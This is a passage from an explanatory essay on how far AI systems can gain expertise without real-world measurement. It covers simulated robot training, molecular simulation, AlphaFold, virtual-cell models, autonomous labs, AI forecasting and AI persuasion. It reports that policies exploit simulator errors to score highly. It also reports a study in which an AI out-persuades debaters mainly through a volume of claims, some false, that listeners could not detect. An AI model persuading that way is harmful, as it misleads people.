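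*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better analysis won't remove the problem, so further progress has to come from better ways of training simulators. One possibility is to make a simulator accurate in the situations the policy encounters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the bound that averages the error over the situations the policy visits in the simulator, so a drone simulator can be badly wrong about flying backwards if the policy never flies backwards.

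These are worst cases, and real robots usually do much better. Errors often partly cancel out, and a robot observes its actual position again before each action, so it can correct small deviations. Total variation can also be large even when an error is harmless. If a simulator predicts one exact position for a drone and the drone ends up a millimetre away, the two outcomes don't overlap, so e is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Aljalbout and colleagues say that a simulator doesn't have to be exact for a policy to transfer, as long as the policy can tolerate the differences.

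Training, however, tends to make the errors matter more. It selects the policy that scores highest in the simulator, and a policy can score highly either because it is good or because the simulator's errors raise its score. If 1,000 policies all have a true score of 50, and the simulator's errors are random with a standard deviation of 5, the best policy will appear to score about 66. The extra 16 points are entirely error. Searching through more policies would raise the top score further without producing a better robot.

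The errors in a physics program are systematic, so a policy can learn to exploit them. In the program that OpenAI used, for example, solid objects can overlap slightly when pressed together. A simulated hand could learn a grip that depends on this overlap and would fail on a real cube. Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimised in a simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice their bound, because the simulator may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the best one.

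Both remedies reduce this problem. A trick that exploits one simulated world often fails in another with different friction or delay, so random variation makes such tricks less rewarding. Real flights by a policy trained in simulation, like Swift's, provide measurements in the situations the policy has learned to reach, where hidden errors in the simulator do the most damage. Practice in generated worlds carries the same risk, but a generated world may have no real counterpart to measure.

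### Running, assembly and table tennis

Walking is one of the clearest successes of simulated training. Aljalbout and colleagues report that it has produced four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain reliably and, more recently, has worked for two-legged robots. In April 2026, a humanoid robot finished the Beijing half-marathon faster than the human record, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*. The result shows how good these robots have become, but not how much of their skill came from simulation.

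Robots with one or two arms have used policies trained in simulation to rearrange objects on a table and assemble parts. These tasks involve more contact than walking, and the contact has to be more precise. Most simulators also treat objects as perfectly rigid, which works better for a metal peg than for a shirt.

Ace, a table tennis robot from Sony AI, is the most impressive recent result in a ball sport. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* explains that Ace improved by playing against itself in simulation before the team transferred its skill to the real robot. Ace has an eight-jointed arm and nine cameras that track the ball's position. It also has three vision systems that use mirrors to follow the ball and measure its spin, according to Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players*.

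In April 2025, Ace played under standard rules with professional umpires. It won three of its five matches against elite players, who had more than ten years' experience and trained for about 20 hours a week. It lost both matches against professionals, winning only one of seven games. SlashGear reports that an improved version won three of four matches in December 2025, losing only to one of the two professionals. Sony says Ace beat professionals again in March 2026, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026).

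Sony reported these later wins itself, and the study published in April 2026 covers only the earlier matches. Sony's claim that Ace was the first robot to reach expert level in any real-world sport is also doubtful if drone racing counts as a sport. Still, table tennis is harder to simulate than a solo flight around a fixed course, because the ball spins, the rubber on the racket grips it, and the opponent tries to exploit the robot's weaknesses. Human players found one weakness, fast topspin shots, which won them most of their points.

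Humanoid robots are further behind. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, one of them rallied with the Olympic table tennis champion Ding Ning. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the robots in this event had no cameras of their own and relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table. The rally lasted 20 exchanges, according to Beijing News' *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026), and the leader of the University of Hong Kong team said that Ding was feeding balls to the robot to keep the rally going.

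The same report shows how much a stated learning time can depend on the chosen starting point. The team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence adapted its table tennis software to a humanoid in about ten days. But it had already been working on the problem for about a year and a half, since autumn 2024, with a robotic arm on a sliding rail.

The Hong Kong team recorded more than 100 hours of play by human coaches and professionals. Its leader, Ping Luo, said that teams collected different amounts of human data, and that his robots played a wider variety of shots than some others, whose legs hardly moved. The recordings may have helped his robots move more like people, but it isn't clear that they helped the robots win. *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (Zhang, 2026) reports that his team lost the final 2–0 to the Peking University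 team.

Ace and Swift suggest that a robot can learn a difficult sport without copying human players, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go, but not that it can do so without real measurements. Aljalbout and colleagues' general method for transferring a policy from simulation to a real robot includes testing it on the robot, adjusting the simulator and training again. Each round requires a robot, a place to run it and often someone to reset it. These rounds are quick for a drone that flies a lap in seconds but slow for a machine that takes an hour to finish a job.

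Robots probably need real trials or human demonstrations most for tasks that involve soft materials, complicated contact or other people. Cloth and food change shape as a robot handles them, so developers often gain more by recording real attempts than by refining a simulator. People are even harder to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually represent them as simple figures with fixed patterns of movement, and that a policy may exploit these false assumptions. A robot that learned to hand over tools in such a simulator might depend on the person always reaching out in the same way.

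## Laboratory biology and materials science: where simulators are weak

People are hard to model in a robot's simulator because nobody knows exactly what laws their behaviour follows. Molecules are hard to simulate even though Erwin Schrödinger published the equation behind nearly all of chemistry in 1926. Nobody can solve that equation exactly for more than a few particles, so chemists don't have a simulator as good as a chess program's. They and biologists work with approximations, measurements, or both.

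### What an exact simulation would cost

Every electron in a material repels every other, so a program has to store a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons instead of working out each one's position separately. Table salt has 28 electrons for each pair of sodium and chlorine atoms. If a program allows only ten positions in each of the three directions of space, each electron has 1,000 possible places, and the 28 together have 1,000^28, or 10^84, arrangements, which is about 10,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

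Physicists therefore solve an easier problem. Their most popular method, density functional theory (DFT), works with the overall density of the electrons instead of tracking them jointly. The computing time for a standard DFT calculation grows roughly with the cube of the system's size, so going from 100 atoms to 10,000 multiplies it by 100³, or a million. The computing time for GW, a more accurate method, grows roughly with the fourth power. The table is based on assumed times of one minute for DFT and 100 minutes for GW, both for 100 atoms.

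| Atoms | DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A human cell has something like 100 trillion atoms.

The approximations also cause errors. A semiconductor's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons can't have, and it determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. The simplest version of DFT often predicts a gap half the true size or less. A refined version of GW, which van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev presented in 2006, is far more accurate. It was still about 8% off for diamond, one of the simplest crystals, so an engineer who needs the gap to within 1% has to measure it.

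Simulating how molecules move also takes a lot of computation. The programs advance in steps of about a femtosecond, so simulating one second takes about 10^15 steps. A computer that ran a billion steps a day would need about 2,700 years.

Even a perfect calculation would describe only an ideal material. A real block of silicon has impurities and defects, and someone has to identify them before a program can predict how the block will behave. This problem is far worse for a living cell.

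A clever system might still find a shortcut. An equation that takes a lot of computation to solve exactly may take much less to solve well enough, and chemists already rely on approximations. They use quick calculations to discard most of a long list of candidate materials, more accurate calculations to discard most of the rest, and then make the few that remain. Neural networks can approximate DFT with a fraction of the computation, although a network trained only on DFT results also reproduces DFT's errors. For at least one famous problem, a network trained on measurements provided a much better shortcut than anyone had found using physics.

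### AlphaFold and the protein archive

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. Predicting the shape from the amino acid sequence was an open problem for about fifty years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the DeepMind system that came close to solving it for single proteins. In a blind test in 2020, the system's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

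AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures rather than by simulating folding. The structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 and held about 170,000 of them when DeepMind trained the system. By a common estimate, measuring one structure costs about $100,000, which would make the archive worth some $17 billion. AlphaFold also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

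Training took about eleven days on 128 TPU cores. Part of the training data was synthetic. DeepMind had an earlier version of the network predict about 350,000 protein shapes that nobody had measured, then trained on its most confident predictions. This made the final system more accurate.

AlphaFold is evidence that a machine can get around an impossible calculation within days by learning from published data. People who had expected protein folding to require a gigantic physics simulation were wrong. But AlphaFold's eleven days of learning followed half a century of laboratory work, and it is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. It is also limited to predicting a protein's shape, which isn't enough to predict what happens to a patient when a drug blocks that protein, and there is no archive of 170,000 clean results for learning to predict that.

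### Virtual cells against simple sums

Several groups are trying to do for whole cells what AlphaFold did for proteins. They are building "virtual cells", models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when someone switches a gene on or off or adds a drug. Some of these models were trained on measurements of tens of millions of cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with methods so simple that nobody would expect them to win. In one test, the models learned from experiments in which researchers had activated 100 genes one at a time and 62 pairs of genes together. They then had to predict the effects of 62 other pairs. The simple competitor added up the separate effects:

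activity with both = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity.

Suppose a gene has an activity of 4.0 (on a logarithmic scale) in an untreated cell, 5.0 when gene A is activated, and 4.5 when gene B is activated. Adding the two increases to the untreated level gives a prediction of 5.5 when both are activated. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this simple addition.

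Adding up the genes' separate effects can't predict interactions, such as two genes that reinforce each other or cancel each other out. The deep models could have improved on the sum here, but they were no better at finding such interactions than a rule that always predicts no change.

The researchers also tested predictions for genes that nobody had altered in the training data. No deep model consistently did better than predicting the average effect of all the other changes. The best method was a simple linear model that had also learned from gene-altering experiments in a different type of cell. Learning from huge collections of ordinary cell measurements helped only a little. That makes sense, because such measurements don't show which gene controls which. Two genes may be active together because one controls the other or because a third controls both, and finding out requires changing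 one of them. The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, so it doesn't rule out better results elsewhere.

The preprint *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* argues that the models' poor results stem largely from badly chosen measures. The argument has some merit, because most genes barely react to any particular change, so a model that always predicts the average can have a small error without helping a biologist choose which gene to target. However, *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets. The 2026 paper *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports the result stated in its title for a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. The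 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out".

Public competitions give a more independent test, since the organisers hold back the answers. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, measured the effects of altering 300 genes in human stem cells and asked entrants to predict some of them. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* says the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on every measure. They got noticeably better at telling the effects of different genes apart, but almost all were worse than the baseline at predicting the activity of each gene. The winning team combined a neural network with ordinary statistics, because networks alone had not reliably beaten the statistics. According to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), a model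 first described in 1970 led the competition for a while and finished 15th.

Entrants also found that exaggerating a model's predictions raised one of the scores, whether or not the model captured more of the biology. Arc switched to a broader set of six measures for the next round.

The 2026 task was closer to entering an unfamiliar domain. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that models had to predict the effects of switching genes down in cell lines they had seen only in an undisturbed state. There was no training set, but teams could use any data they had. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won against about 1,500 competitors. It credits a new algorithm and its own collection of gene-altering experiments in more than 200 cell lines. Illumina has a commercial interest in the value of measured data, but the headline of DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案*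 (2026) reports that the top seven entries all drew on real experiments. This agrees with the earlier finding by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues.

Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds cell models, argues that for some purposes, better measurements would help more than measuring additional cells. These models estimate how active a gene is from its RNA, and the company says in an announcement of its own research that many current techniques capture fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell.

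The most promising result so far comes from CellGemma, an open model trained on more than 564 million cell states. Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* reports that the model captures nearly 50% more true biological signal than a simple average. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the underlying figures in *ИИ Google нашёл препараты, которые помогли уничтожить устойчивые опухолевые клетки* (2026). Across 32 datasets, CellGemma recovered about 49% of the signal recoverable from the measurements, compared with about 33% for the average. It was also the only general model to beat the average on every dataset.

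So the simulator still misses half of the recoverable signal and is far from able to replace experiments, but it was good enough to choose them. Researchers ran more than a million virtual trials to find drugs that would make resistant thyroid cancer cells vulnerable to immune therapy, and picked five drugs to test in the laboratory. One raised the level of the protein that the therapy targets in all three cell lines tested, and helped immune cells kill the cancer cells in two of them. The published accounts don't include a comparison with five drugs chosen by an experienced biologist, so it is hard to tell how much the model contributed. Nobody has tested the drug together with immune therapy in patients.

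### GNoME and the A-Lab

Crystals are simpler than cells, and materials scientists can roughly check them with density functional theory (DFT). Google DeepMind's GNoME used DFT to search for new materials. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner et al., 2023) describes a loop in which a neural network picks promising crystals, DFT calculates their energy, and the network trains on the results. GNoME found 2.2 million candidate structures. About 380,000 of them were classed as stable, meaning that no combination of other known materials has a lower calculated energy. Other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures.

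Those 736 are good evidence that the predictions are often right. But the great majority of the 380,000 existed only as calculations, which describe perfect crystals at absolute zero. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many were small variations on known materials, and others contained scarce radioactive elements.

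The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to turn such predictions into real powders. Software trained on published recipes proposed how to make each compound, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and another program identified the product from its X-ray pattern. When a recipe failed, the system tried another. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

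In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main reasons were that the automatic X-ray analysis was unreliable and that the calculations assumed each element sits in its own fixed places in the crystal. In many real compounds, two elements share the same places at random. By their account, about two thirds of the reported successes were probably disordered materials of this kind that chemists already knew.

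Gerbrand Ceder, the head of the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The work holds up as a demonstration of robotics, since the robots mixed and heated the powders quickly and without help. But the system misjudged its own results, a mistake a Go program avoids because the game has exact rules. Training on those misjudged results would have led the system to overestimate the accuracy of its predictions.

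### Language models at the bench

A language model can also assist a person who does the physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind because they were concerned that AI might help untrained people acquire dangerous skills. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on standard virology-related tasks without a teacher. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the best models of mid-2025.

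Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Too few people succeeded for this difference to be meaningful. People with models did slightly better on other measures. They got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and did better at one of the easier tasks (68.8% against 55.3%). Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

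The trial tested novices working with an assistant, so it doesn't measure how much accurate information the models could provide. A participant could ask the wrong question, ignore a good answer or have unsteady hands, and part of laboratory skill is tacit. But the models did cause some of the failures, because they often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so watching somebody do the work may have helped more than reading an explanation. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and a similar trial with current ones might turn out differently.

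Anthropic says that Claude helped discover a previously unknown system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 23 September 2026). The New York Times then asked in a headline, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

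Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic said only that Claude "helped". But if the Copenhagen group is right, the discovery is poor evidence that a system can get such results from public data, because Claude would have had access to four years of unpublished laboratory work and contributed an interpretation of it. A fair assessment would need a full record of what the group told Claude and how it responded.

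### Physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky has argued that an intelligent enough system would need far less data than scientists suppose. His 2008 story *That Alien Message* imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, one each second. The flickers form a message of about four million bits, which is one frame of a film from a universe with different physics. A new frame arrives every ten years. Scientists study each one intensively, and by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

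The story's moral is that people use what they observe very inefficiently. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

He accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But 20 bits are enough in principle to pick one possibility out of a million. The laws of physics might fit into a few thousand bits, while an ordinary photograph contains millions, so the amount of data is not the obstacle.

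The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied that the data also have to be about the right thing. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, yet a video of two falling apples shows them moving straight down side by side. If the apples weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes them several billion times harder than their attraction does. Henry Cavendish detected this kind of attraction in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

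Bayes' rule shows why more frames would not help. For two theories A and B and some data D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)].

The last fraction compares how well the theories predicted the data. Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same pixels for a falling apple, so the fraction is 1, and even a million frames don't change the odds. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his essay that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

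A similar problem arises with the constants within a theory. The acceleration of a falling apple is g = GM/R², where G is the strength of gravity, M is the mass of the Earth and R is its radius. A good video with a ruler in it would give g. But if G were twice as large and the Earth half as heavy, the video would look the same, so it can't give G or M separately. Cavendish's experiment can separate them because he knew the mass of the lead balls whose attraction he measured.

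Yudkowsky's claim is defensible if it is only about coming up with a theory. Mathematicians invented the geometry of general relativity before Einstein needed it, and a powerful mind could presumably do the same. titotal was attacking the stronger claim that the system would have good grounds to believe the theory, and that claim fails. titotal also tricked readers by illustrating the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass that were generated by computer without using general relativity.

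Biology has far more unknown constants than gravity does. By reasoning alone, an AI system may well rule out most explanations of why a drug works, because they contradict something already published. But it can't determine the dose at which the drug begins to damage the liver unless the answer can be derived from existing measurements.

### Experiments on calendar time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected to the whole idea in the same year as Yudkowsky's story. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he gave that name to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He wrote that no mind could work out how the human body functions by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Getting them requires experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He expected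 that scientists would one day simulate cells and run the simulations very fast, but thought they would still have to test them at the speed of real cells.

The virtual-cell competitions support Kelly's last point, since the organisers had to make their own measurements before they could score anyone. But he seems to have been too pessimistic about reading, because AlphaFold extracted more from an existing archive than the people who built the archive could.

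*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that people often have all the pieces of an invention for centuries before anyone puts them together. The ancient Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. The essay lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose better ones. It suggests that a greater intelligence might need only ten experiments to learn what a lesser one learns from a thousand.

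Choosing experiments well can sometimes greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 substances causes a reaction, and a laboratory can test any mixture of them. Testing one at a time could take 999 experiments. Testing a mixture of half of them shows which half contains the substance, and repeatedly halving the remaining candidates identifies it in at most ten experiments. This works only if each test gives a clear yes or no and the other substances in the mixture don't obscure the result.

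Reading public data and running simulations doesn't work for measuring a quantity. If measurement errors are random, averaging n measurements reduces the error only by a factor of √n. A researcher whose single measurements are typically off by 10% needs about 100 of them to get within 1%, and 10,000 to get within 0.1%. A cleverer researcher might design a better instrument, but someone would still have to build it.

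*Think Twice* also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which the essay puts at about 168 bits. The participants already knew what Napoleon looked like, so the picture only had to distinguish him from the other faces they knew. A picture that small could not have shown them what a stranger looked like. Similarly, a small experiment may be enough for a system that has read a field's literature to choose between explanations it already has, but discovering an unexpected mechanism takes more data.

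### Laboratories that run themselves

A system that needs real trials can still run them quickly. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes an early success. A robot moved around an ordinary laboratory at the University of Liverpool and did 688 experiments in eight days. It could vary ten ingredients and conditions to find a better mixture for producing hydrogen from water using light. The best mixture it found was six times as active as the one it started from. Software with no knowledge of chemistry chose each batch of experiments by applying a statistical method to the results so far.

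In February 2026, OpenAI reported a much larger experiment with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to design the next set. Over six rounds, the companies tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40% compared with the previous best.

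The time needed depends on the number of rounds, as in Yudkowsky's scenario of proteins ordered by email. More robots could have tested more mixtures per round but would not have made a round shorter. If each result took a year, as it might for the effect of a drug on ageing mice, six rounds would take six years.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want AI systems in general to learn this way. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that systems trained on human writing will run out of useful material and can't easily go beyond what people know. They propose agents that act in the world for months or years and learn from measurable consequences, such as a person's heart rate, an exam result or the strength of a new material. People would still guide which measurements count as success.

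This would give a machine answers to questions nobody has asked before, which the published literature can't provide. It needs sound measurements, as the problems with the A-Lab's X-ray analysis show. It also can't go faster than the physical processes being tested. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this and count it as a possible safety advantage, because a new drug will still need trials that take time, and this may naturally limit how fast AI systems improve.

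## Forecasting and persuasion: where the subject is people

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems matched the best human forecasters on one well-known test and changed people's minds by text more effectively than champion debaters. They did so even though there is no accurate simulator of human affairs and nobody can rerun an election to check a result, as a chemist can rerun an experiment. Kahneman and Klein also thought that long-range political events give people practically nothing from which to develop intuition.

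### Experts without special knowledge

One of Sotala's main examples of what better thinking could achieve is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The best of them, called superforecasters, had no special knowledge of most of the subjects but reportedly did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data.

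Superforecasters reportedly did about 30% better than the average analyst who could read secret material, but Sotala warns in a footnote that the evidence for this is thin. The figure comes from a Washington Post article by David Ignatius, who cited an unnamed participant in the project. Tetlock believes the claim, but the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* is a more open comparison with a less dramatic result. It reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on 38 questions from a tournament about risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

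Superforecasters make up for what they don't know by breaking a question into parts and researching each one. When Bill Flack had to predict whether investigators would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains, he first looked up whether it could still be detected after several years. He then listed the ways it could have got there, including poisoning by Israel or a Palestinian enemy, and someone contaminating the body later to frame Israel. Sotala suggested in 2017 that an AI system could follow the same procedure and research all the parts at once.

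### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. If f is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the version Sotala uses is

B = 2(f − o)².

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5. In the Good Judgment Project's first year, superforecasters averaged 0.25 and the other participants 0.37.

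Even a perfect forecaster can't usually score zero. If p is the true chance of the event, given everything anyone could know at the time, the average score is

2p(1 − p) + 2(f − p)².

For an event with a true chance of 80%, a forecaster who says 80% will average a Brier score of 0.32 (on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better), and one who says 100% will average 0.40. Better analysis can remove the extra 0.08, but the remaining 0.32 comes from chance. So when a machine only equals the best people, it may have stopped improving, or both may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

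### AI forecasters against the best people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test made up of questions about events whose outcomes are not yet known. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates others from databases of economic figures, armed conflicts and share prices.

In March 2026, superforecasters were still ahead of AI systems. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports scores of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system on the market questions, where 50 is coin-flip guessing and 100 is perfect foresight. By July the gap had nearly closed, and Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and the superforecasters.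 The p-value for the company Cassi AI's entry was 0.41, which means that equally accurate forecasters would often differ by that much through luck, so the result is consistent with equal skill but doesn't prove it.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark's human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn. However, a reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that the benchmark also favours people in one respect. It compares a single AI system with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

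Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants can see the market's current price and could copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the price they were given, after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's entry and the superforecasters came closest. Part of the tie between people and machines may therefore reflect information that both got from the market.

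The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said in February that AI systems were not yet as good as its professional forecasters but might pass them by mid-2027. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals still beat the bots in a tournament on events between January and May. The comparison used 99 of the tournament's questions and matched a team of ten professionals against the ten best of 173 bots.

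On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hundreds of people and bots took part, but the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Forecasters also scored higher the longer they stayed close to the truth, which probably helps a program that can update its forecasts day and night.

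### History as a practice ground

Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This is impressively quick for a specialised forecaster, but most of the bot's ability presumably came from the general language models it used.

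Fast research also helps. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with the AI forecasting startup Preseen, says that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results published by Ethiopia's electoral board. The writer once thought that AI's weaker judgement would hold it back, but he now thinks people often use judgement because they don't have time for a proper analysis.

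Forecasting also lets an AI system practice on past events, which most work with people does not allow. A forecast rarely changes the event it is about, so a developer can give a bot only the information available on some past date, ask it what will happen next, and check the answer against history, without having to simulate society. Hindustan Times reports that startups rerun the same questions as often as they like, changing the bot's instructions or data each time.

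Testing a bot on past questions only works if it doesn't already know the outcome. It may have read about the event in training, or a search may return a page that somebody edited after the event. For this reason, *AI Forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on papers that claim superforecaster-level accuracy on past questions. Tests on future events avoid the problem, but the developer has to wait for the answers.

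The historical record also lacks the outcomes of actions that nobody took. A government that wants to know how a new policy would affect crime has data only from the policy it chose. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions, and that experts expect gradual improvement. Expertise means choosing good actions, so this weakness matters more than a gain of a few points on ForecastBench.

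### What nobody can foresee

Weather forecasts are no better than chance beyond about 15 days. Political forecasts also get worse at longer range, though less predictably. Sotala cites Tetlock's finding that forecasters can predict geopolitical events reasonably well up to about a year ahead, and that their accuracy falls towards chance at three to five years. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months, and nobody has had good AI forecasters for long enough to test them over several years.

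Rare events are difficult for a different reason, which is that they provide few cases to test forecasts against. Suppose a certain kind of revolution has a 1% chance of happening in any country in a given year. One forecaster always says 1%, and another always says 3%. The second forecaster overstates the risk threefold, but their Brier scores will differ by only 0.0008 on average. It would take roughly 400 independent cases to tell reliably which forecaster is better, and the event would happen in only about four of them. An AI system that learns from past revolutions has equally few examples, however fast it reads.

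The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare, surprising events such as revolutions, Prospect reports. They had earlier found major flaws in the methods of published models for predicting civil wars, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

### Champion debaters against AI

Persuasion gives quicker feedback because a persuader can ask listeners what they think before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

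In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated the position again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect relative to this group.

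The study set the human persuaders up to do well. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the ten policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, and ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the most persuasive among them.

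| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from a separate comparison within the coaching experiment. In that experiment, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they used more facts, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

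The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, its advantage disappeared, and it did exactly as well as the coached champion debaters. The setup may have exaggerated the difference a little, because people could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied.

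Speed probably mattered because it let the AI make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when it was slowed down. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making false claims. A system can therefore become very persuasive without becoming a reliable source on the subject it is arguing about.

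### Real money and lasting effects

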